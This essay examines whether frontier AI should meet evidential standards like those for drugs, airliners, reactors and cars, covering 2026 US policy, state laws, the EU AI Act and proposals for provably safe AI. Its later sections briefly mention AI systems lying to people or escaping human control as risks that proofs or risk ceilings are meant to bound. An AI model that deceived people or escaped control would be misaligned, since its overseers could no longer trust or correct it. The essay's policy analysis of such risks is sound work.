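# Whether AI should be held to the same evidential standards as other regulated technologies

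## What an evidential standard is, and what "the same standard" could mean

Governments let some dangerous products, such as medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, onto the market only after the maker has produced evidence that they are safe enough. Companies can sell most ordinary software without such evidence, and courts and regulators deal with harm after it happens. Cars fall in between. A new model has to meet safety standards before it goes on sale, but in the United States the manufacturer certifies this itself, and recalls and lawsuits deal with many of the defects found later. These products face different evidential standards. An evidential standard is a rule about who must show what, to whom, with what kind and strength of evidence, and by when. Artificial intelligence has mostly been treated like ordinary software, and researchers, companies and politicians disagree over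 whether its most capable systems should face a stricter standard.

In 2026 the disagreement reached the White House. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order under which new AI models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medicines in the United States. The administration dropped the idea within a month. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied President Trump against a government testing regime. Trump signed a different order on June 2, and Sacks wrote that it "expressly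 forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). In October the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made the drug comparison again on a podcast. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In December the libertarian Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* objected that a system of government approval would eliminate the best outcomes of AI along with the worst.

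### The five parts of a standard

Hassett and Hinton both pointed to the FDA, but "like a drug" leaves a lot open. A complete evidential standard settles five things:

1. Who bears the burden of proof, that is, the duty to supply the evidence and to lose if it is missing.
2. What claim that party must show. It could be that the product harms nobody, that its benefits exceed its harms, or that the chance of some accident is below a stated figure.
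3. How strong the evidence must be, from a reasonable suspicion up to near certainty.
4. What kinds of evidence count, such as the maker's own tests, trials by outsiders or years of accident records.
5. When the evidence is due.

Changing any one of these can reverse the outcome for the same product. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper which proposes that AI developers should have to show that risk is below an acceptable level, mentions infant cribs as a household product for which regulators often want positive evidence of safety. Suppose a crib has a new kind of folding side. A laboratory folds the side 3,000 times and the latch never slips, but nobody knows how the latch behaves after two years in a damp bedroom. If the maker bears the burden of proof, the crib can't be sold until someone runs an ageing test. If the regulator bears it, the crib can be sold without that test, because the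 regulator can't show that the latch fails.

The claim being tested matters just as much, and the car is a better example of this. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. An evil god offers a gift that would make everybody's days easier, but each year a thousand young people, picked by lot, must die for it. Nearly all of Calabresi's law students refused it, and he then asked them how the gift differed from the automobile. Cars killed 39,254 Americans in 2024. Wittasek, an engineer, concludes that any technology fails if you pitch it by its harms. That's true, but it is an objection only to a standard that counts harms and ignores benefits. Carmakers could never sell a car if they had to show that cars kill nobody, but if they had to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, most people would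 apparently say they had done so.

The five parts show how far apart the statements of 2026 were. Hassett specified how strong the evidence must be ("proven") and when it is due (before release). He also asked for more than the FDA, his own comparison, requires, since it approves many drugs with known side effects. Hinton's main concern was the burden. Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'* describes his proposal as an outside regulator taking over a judgement that companies now mostly make for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further than either of them when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. In a passage quoted in eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, he said that no estimate of the risk of catastrophe, from 12% down to 0.1%, was remotely acceptable, and that developers should not train a model without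 "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under control. Altman's demand moves the deadline from a model's release back to its training, which neither Hassett nor Hinton had asked for.

A scheme can also look like a standard while missing a part of one. One plan under discussion in May would have had intelligence and cybersecurity officials review new models, though a bad review would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, complains that a review without consequences is no real oversight. On the definition above she is right, because nobody bears a burden of proof if nobody loses when the evidence is poor. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* makes the related point that a model has not passed a safety review just because it went to the National Security Agency before going on sale. By August the problem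 seems to have been the reverse. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of advanced models on "unspecified criteria". ARI has its own federal blueprint to promote, so its description should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, though, developers could lose without knowing what they had failed to show, and so could not know what to test for.

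Hatheway worries more about the kinds of evidence. Drug companies run their trials within a framework that the FDA sets, whereas AI companies test in private, and most of the people able to check the results work for those companies. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a similar concern late in 2026 when he asked for international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. This was one of four "guardrails" in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

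### Before and after

Regulation comes in two broad styles, which differ in when evidence is due. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must satisfy before an activity starts, such as licensing requirements. The European Union's AI Act works this way for systems it classes as high-risk. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, developers must go through processes meant to ensure safety before anyone uses the system, and they can either follow official standards, in which case the law presumes they comply, or submit the system to a national authority for testing.

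Ex post regulation acts after harm or a breach, through liability, recalls and fines. British roads in the 1930s show that it can work, but also that many people can die before it is introduced. Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931, and several thousand people a year died before it introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. After the new limit came in, police issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year, and road deaths fell by over 10 per cent, according to Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, would rely mostly on ex post regulation.

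The systems in dispute are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from one of the leading developers, would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, so a threshold based on what models can do might make more sense later.

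People most want evidence about whether an AI system is aligned. A system is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations where nobody has tested it. Most of the difficulty comes from those untested situations.

### What a passed test is worth

One failure can refute a claim of safety, but no number of passed tests can prove it. This testing asymmetry comes from the logic of the claim and isn't peculiar to computers. For example, the claim that a folding crib's latch never slips covers every crib, every bedroom and every year of use. A laboratory can test only a sample of these, so a latch that has held through 3,000 folds might still slip on the next one.

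Instead of "never", engineers claim that failures happen at less than some rate, and tests can give measurable support for that claim. If a product fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the latch slips once in 1,000 folds. Then 3,000 clean folds would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so a laboratory that sees 3,000 clean folds can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

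This arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble the use. Folding a latch in a dry laboratory gives little evidence about how latches perform in damp conditions. AI has the same problem, but its tests can differ from its use in far more ways. Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, drawing on work at the American standards institute NIST, notes that autonomous systems may meet such a wide range of conditions that testing them all is a major challenge. This is a difference of degree, since drugs, latches and aircraft engines face the testing asymmetry too. The asymmetry alone therefore can't justify a special burden on AI or excuse it from a burden that drugmakers already carry.

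### Three readings of "the same"

People who want stricter rules for AI often say that they are asking for nothing special. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in an explainer that companies in every other sector, "from automobiles and pharmaceuticals to sandwiches", must give satisfactory evidence of safety before release, and that AI should be no different. It adds that placing higher standards on products with greater potential for harm is sensible and consistent. Both claims can be true, but only if "no different" doesn't refer to the steps that a company goes through, because sandwich makers don't have to run clinical trials as drug companies do.

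"The same standard" has at least three meanings, and they come apart in practice.

"The same standard" could mean *the same procedure*, with AI developers going through the steps that makers of some other product go through, including the same sort of trials, filings and reviewer. This is the natural way to read Hassett and Hinton. The procedure already exists, but it was designed for something else. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body to manage, even though he also thinks that AI "really is different" from earlier software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports a related criticism of the AI Act, that whether compliance makes anything safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which processes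 would prevent which harms.

"The same standard" could mean the same ceiling on risk. Regulators would carry over a risk threshold, which is a stated probability and severity of harm that an activity may not exceed, and let developers choose how to show that they are under it. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan look to nuclear energy and aviation for lessons on such thresholds. British regulators also impose a duty to reduce risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. A ceiling per flight hour or per reactor-year has no obvious equivalent for a model that millions of people use for different things, and the result may depend heavily on whether one counts risk per user, per year or per model.

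*The same rule relating evidence to stakes.* On this reading, regulators copy the principle behind the steps and the figure, which is that the more harm a mistaken approval would do, the surer a regulator should be before giving it. That principle explains why sandwiches and drugs are treated so differently, and only on this reading of the three do the Future of Life Institute's two sentences fit together comfortably. Sceptics could accept it as well. The Cato Institute's essay recalls earlier alarms over the Y2K computer bug and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks basic, and quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer on what is lost when captains never leave port. Interpreted as a claim about stakes, its argument is that the likely harm from AI is smaller than the worriers think and the harm from refusing approval is larger. That is a factual disagreement, which evidence could in principle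 shift.

In an invented case, the three readings lead to opposite verdicts on one model. A developer offers hospitals an AI model that adjusts patients' doses. The developer has done everything a drug company would do, including a trial on 3,000 patients under an outside reviewer, with no serious injuries. The regulator's ceiling for comparable drugs is one serious injury per 1,000 patients, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The model passes on the same-procedure reading and, by the arithmetic above, just barely passes on the same-ceiling reading.

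The regulator might have accepted 95 per cent confidence for the drug because, if that decision was wrong, injuries would appear one patient at a time and doctors would stop prescribing it. A faulty update to the model could reach every hospital on the same night, so a wrong decision would do much more harm. A regulator who applies the same rule relating evidence to stakes might therefore want 99.9 per cent confidence in the model, which takes about 6,900 clean cases, and refuse approval with only 3,000.

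The stakes rule can also be more lenient than requiring the same procedure. Suppose the developer offers the same model, this time with no trial, for drafting appointment letters that a clerk reads before posting. A regulator who requires the same procedure must reject it because there was no trial. A regulator who goes by the stakes can approve it, because the worst likely mistake is a letter that the clerk corrects. A regulator with only a ceiling can't decide until someone has estimated how often clerks miss an error and how often a missed error hurts a patient.

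## What other technologies must show, and what AI must show now

American regulators decided long ago how much evidence to require for medicines, aircraft, reactors and cars, and their requirements differ greatly. The table breaks each requirement into the five parts of a standard. The last row shows the rules for frontier AI as of December 2026.

| Product | Who supplies the evidence | What they must show | How strong | What counts | When |
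|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | The maker | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | "Substantial evidence" of effect | Controlled trials in people | Before human trials, before sale and during sale |
| Airliners (US) | The manufacturer | Catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable", and no single failure causes one | About one in a billion per flight hour, plus engineering judgement | Safety analysis, tests, service records | Before certification, with follow-up in service |
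| Reactors (US) | The applicant or operator | Adequate protection of the public | "Reasonable assurance" | Compliance with detailed rules, supported by risk assessment | Before operation and throughout it |
| Cars (US) | The manufacturer; the regulator, if the two dispute a defect | The car meets each federal standard and has no safety defect | Pass or fail on set tests | Mostly the manufacturer's own tests | Before sale, without prior review; recalls afterwards |
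| Ordinary software | The person who claims harm | Breach of contract, negligence or a defect | More likely than not | Whatever a court admits | After harm |
| Frontier AI | The developer | In some US states, that it has a risk plan and follows it; in the EU, that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | No stated level | Mostly the developer's own evaluations | Around release, with incident reports later |

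Sceptics are right that nobody in the table has to prove that a product is free of flaws. American car law, for example, protects the public only from "unreasonable" risk. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) quotes the legal test for a reactor as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection – not the elimination of all risk". But makers of drugs, airliners and reactors still have to show a great deal.

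### Drugs

A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. It can impose a "clinical hold", which prevents the company from starting the trial until the FDA lifts it. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people, to look for obvious harm and find a dose, and end with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment.

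To sell a new drug, a company needs "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA traditionally read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

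By convention, a drug trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce results at least as good by luck no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. A useless drug would then succeed in two independent trials with a probability of at most 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. This limits how often useless drugs are approved. The figure doesn't measure what share of patients an approved drug helps or how often it causes side effects.

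Drug trials provide limited evidence about rare side effects. Under its E1 guidance, the FDA expects companies to have treated about 1,500 people in total with a drug for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. As a rule of thumb, if none of the 1,500 has a given reaction, its rate is unlikely to be above about one in 500. A reaction that kills one user in 10,000 would have only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing even once among them, yet it would kill about 100 people if a million took the drug.

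The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after it approves them. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the agency can demand further studies or withdraw its approval. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### How drug approval tightened

A 1906 law let the federal government act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but gave it no power to review them before they went on sale. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour and appearance but didn't test for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because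 the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within a short review period, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Companies sold it as a sedative in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children whose mothers took it while pregnant. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Meanwhile the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely run trials, which needed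 no permission. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs work and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling them. It also gave the agency control over human trials.

This history gives supporters of AI approval several arguments. Waiting for harm before acting failed badly in 1937, when a cheap animal test would have detected the poison. Even a weak form of review before sale worked in 1961. The market also did a poor job of separating drugs that worked from those that didn't. After 1962, the FDA reviewed medicines it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

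Sceptics can point to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 argument that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, with little benefit to patients. The law's share of the fall is disputed, since introductions also fell in other countries. Still, people who die waiting for a drug are much harder to count than people who die from one, and a regulator who hears only about the second group will tend to be too cautious.

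Sceptics can also say that Congress tightened the rules after particular disasters, when scientists already knew how to test for the harm or could soon learn. This seems to me the more important point for AI. The history is a good argument for requiring existing tests, but a weaker one for withholding approval until somebody invents new ones.

### Airliners

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires that a "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is about a hundred times higher for failures that would seriously injure or kill a few people, and higher still for milder failures.

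The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s, when they were deciding what to require of Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Because checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft certified this way have been acceptably safe in service.

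The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a type of aircraft will never crash. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. One failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times, so it would probably never happen. But if the aircraft had 100 such conditions, the fleet would be expected to suffer about nine catastrophes.

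The FAA states that the figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates. They also leave out the chance of pilot error, because the agency doesn't think anyone can usefully quantify it. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the manufacturer can't dismiss it by calculating that it won't. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

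No manufacturer could fly a prototype for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers calculate the aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the probability of losing it in any given hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If all three hydraulic lines run past the same wheel, one burst tyre could cut them all. Manufacturers therefore have to look separately for shared causes of failure, such as fires, bird strikes and maintenance errors.

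Even in aviation, regulators don't always insist on a number, because some things don't fit this method. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that testing every state may be impossible. It relies instead on "development assurance", in which engineers follow a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking them and verifying the design. The process gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse. For some evacuation equipment, nobody can assign a probability because emergencies vary so much, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

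Regulatory approval is only as reliable as the assumptions that the regulator checks. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified before it carried passengers, but two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Congress responded with a 2020 law that called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's current guidance implements that instruction.

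### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that a reactor gives "adequate protection" to the public, a phrase that Congress left undefined. According to the NRC staff history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, early regulators assumed certain severe accidents, estimated the consequences conservatively, and relied on several layers of defence. No method existed for calculating the remaining risk until 1975.

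That method is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system then fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years. Its emergency generators all fail together in one of every 1,000 such losses, and the operators then fail to restore power soon enough in one case out of ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 per year. The analysts add up all the routes they have thought of to get the plant's core damage frequency.

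The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all the other accidents Americans generally face. A similar goal limits cancer deaths within ten miles. These risks are hard to calculate for each plant, so the NRC uses simpler benchmarks, according to the NRC history. Core damage should be expected less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. For changes to existing plants, the benchmark for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated, is once in 100,000 reactor-years.

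If 100 reactors all just met the first benchmark, one core would be damaged per century on average. But the NRC doesn't license plants on the basis of their calculated figures, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too great to use such objectives as licensing standards. They use the objectives mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. A plant that complies with the regulations is normally considered to provide adequate protection. The health goals also leave out contaminated land, and the commissioners acknowledged that nobody could quantify how well a plant is run in the same way as the other objectives.

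In a risk study of five plants, the NRC cautioned against taking calculated core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 per year at face value. Experience had uncovered failures, such as leaking seals on reactor coolant pumps, that analysts recognised less well in 1975.

The commission also tried to limit the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity to one in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent years looking for a workable definition of "large" and gave up in 1993. The rules are still changing. Part 53, a new optional licensing route, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed a proposal about health objectives before finalizing it.

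Regulators licensed nuclear reactors for about two decades before anyone could estimate the risk properly. The lack of a trustworthy risk estimate for AI therefore doesn't by itself rule out licensing, unless the licence depends on such an estimate. The comparison is imperfect, because reactor designers could at least describe the physics of the accidents they feared.

### Cars and ordinary software

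American carmakers certify their own models, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys and tests a sample of them. European countries instead require official approval before sale.

In one test under U.S. motor vehicle safety standard 208, which covers protecting people in crashes, the car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with a belted dummy the size of an average man inside. An index of head injury, calculated from the acceleration of the dummy's head, must not exceed 700. A pass shows that the forces on that dummy in that kind of crash stayed within the limit, but not how often the car will crash or what would happen to its driver at 60 miles an hour. Most of the Americans who die on the roads each year are presumably in crashes involving vehicles that met every applicable standard.

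Manufacturers that find a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If a manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA has to investigate and make the case for a recall. So although the manufacturer has to make sure that the car meets the written standards, the burden of proving most dangers that the standards didn't anticipate falls on the regulator.

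Ordinary software doesn't even need a self-certificate. Companies sell it under contracts that usually promise little, and a customer who is harmed can sue for breach of contract, negligence or, in some cases, a defective product. In an American civil court, the customer generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. This is the only numerical threshold in the regime, and it applies to whether the software caused the harm, not to how often software may fail. European law is becoming stricter. Under a revised directive for products that go on sale after December 8, 2026, software counts as a product, and people it injures can win compensation without proving negligence.

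### Frontier AI in December 2026

In the United States, frontier AI is still closer to ordinary software than to anything else in the table. On June 2 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew a previous version after technology executives had assembled for the signing.

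The executive order on AI mainly concerns cybersecurity. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking (secret tests of what their models can do). But participation is voluntary. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the order imposes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House even denied conducting oversight of AI models.

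This review, like the FDA's review of a planned drug trial, lasts up to 30 days. But it is voluntary for AI developers, whereas a drug company can't skip the FDA's review or start the trial if the FDA imposes a hold. The order therefore puts no formal burden of proof on anybody.

The review process may be stricter in practice than on paper. It is optional, but TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that it could still influence how companies build, evaluate and deliver models. ARI, which wants more regulation, has complained about blocked releases. The Cato Institute wants less regulation, but its *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* also criticises how the White House has applied its evaluation framework, and treats this as a warning about arbitrary power. The two groups agree on little else, so their complaints deserve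 some weight.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed another accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. This accord is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it.

As of December 2, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors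 proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

The binding American rules therefore come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators have also addressed frontier developers in SB 315.

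California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but sets no limit on its probability. The law makes a company's standard easier for outsiders to see, but lets the company choose it. A company could therefore publish a plan that tolerates a fairly high chance of catastrophe and still comply, as long as it described the plan honestly and followed it.

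Not all states are moving towards stricter rules. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department has also had orders since December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

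The European Union demands more. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

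The European Commission doesn't have to approve a model before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer can therefore face penalties or restrictions if its evidence is poor, which is the closest any of these AI rules come to a burden of proof. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. The 10²⁵ figure only determines which models the duties cover and doesn't limit harm, as the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure does.

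### AI inside regulated products

When a company builds AI into a product that is already regulated, the existing rules for that product still apply. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Most such devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't always require a clinical trial. The European Union plans further duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but has postponed them until August 2028.

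Aviation is the clearest example of how the same technology can face different standards depending on its use. The FAA's general safety requirement applies, with some exceptions, to any onboard equipment or system, so a manufacturer that used a language model to help control an airliner would have to show that catastrophic failures were extremely improbable. If an airline used the same model to recommend films on seatback screens, the FAA would mostly want to know that the screen system couldn't start a fire or interfere with anything important.

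In both cases the FAA would assess the model as part of an aircraft, and the company seeking certification would have to supply the evidence. The developer that trained the model might have no duty to the FAA. It could also sell the same model to a bank, a school and a chemical company, and no American regulator would have to approve the model itself first.

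## Whether the demand for proof can be met

American developers can sell a frontier model without anyone's approval, and sceptics defend this partly by saying that nobody could prove such a model safe. Whether they are right depends on what counts as proof. People who call for proof mean at least three different things by it, and developers could supply some far more easily than others.

The most literal demand is for a mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. They say a company that wants to be sure its AI never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon should never run a version without a proof of this. They compare this to FDA approval, although the FDA asks for controlled trials, which don't provide mathematical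 proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to supply a "quantitative safety guarantee", which could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance that the system breaks a safety rule.

Other people want developers to show that risk is below a numerical limit. Under the scheme in *Affirmative safety*, regulators would set a ceiling for each type of risk, and a formal proof would be only one kind of evidence that a developer is below it. The paper's illustrative ceilings include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper gives no period for these ceilings, so a developer wouldn't know whether 1 in 100,000 applied to a year, to one model or to the whole future. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, writes that the safety of very advanced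 systems "must be proven" before companies develop them. But he then asks for evidence that the risk of extinction is below an acceptable level, so he also wants a numerical limit.

The third demand is for agreement among scientists. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The statement sets no threshold for scientific consensus and names nobody to judge when it has been reached. Scientists don't seem close to a consensus. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about existing AI systems, which they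 attribute to the speed of technical change. Scientists would also need evidence to reach a consensus, so this demand depends on what proofs and tests can establish.

### What a mathematical proof would cover

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a safety proof into three components. Suppose a company makes a machine that prints DNA to order. The *safety specification* defines what the machine must never do, such as print any sequence on a list of dangerous viruses. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings behave, including how commands become molecules. The *verifier* checks that the machine meets the specification for every possible command, assuming the world model is right. Testing can't do this, because no laboratory could try every command.

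Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, because they would only have to trust the checker.

The main objection is that nobody has proved the specification or the world model correct. If the company leaves a virus off the list, the theorem stays true but the machine prints the virus. The theorem also stays true if a customer orders two harmless fragments and joins them into a virus at home. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A proof applies to a formal description of a product, and the real product may differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally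 verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, though this seems much less likely than a virus missing from the list.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to specify than a DNA printer. If the rule is that it must never give harmful advice, the world model has to include people, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest a proof that holds for a range of possible human behaviour. That could work, but the wider the range, the less the chatbot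 can safely do, because someone could use even a fact like the boiling point of water to cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection about world models. One is that the proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that obeys the rule in the model will obey it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent after a million steps, or about twelve days. Estimating ε also requires observation.

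They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But the AI might have an accurate model that no human can read or check. Finally, they say every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. I think this is their best reply. It is a good reason to do the research, but it also means a proof is only as good as the evidence for its assumptions.

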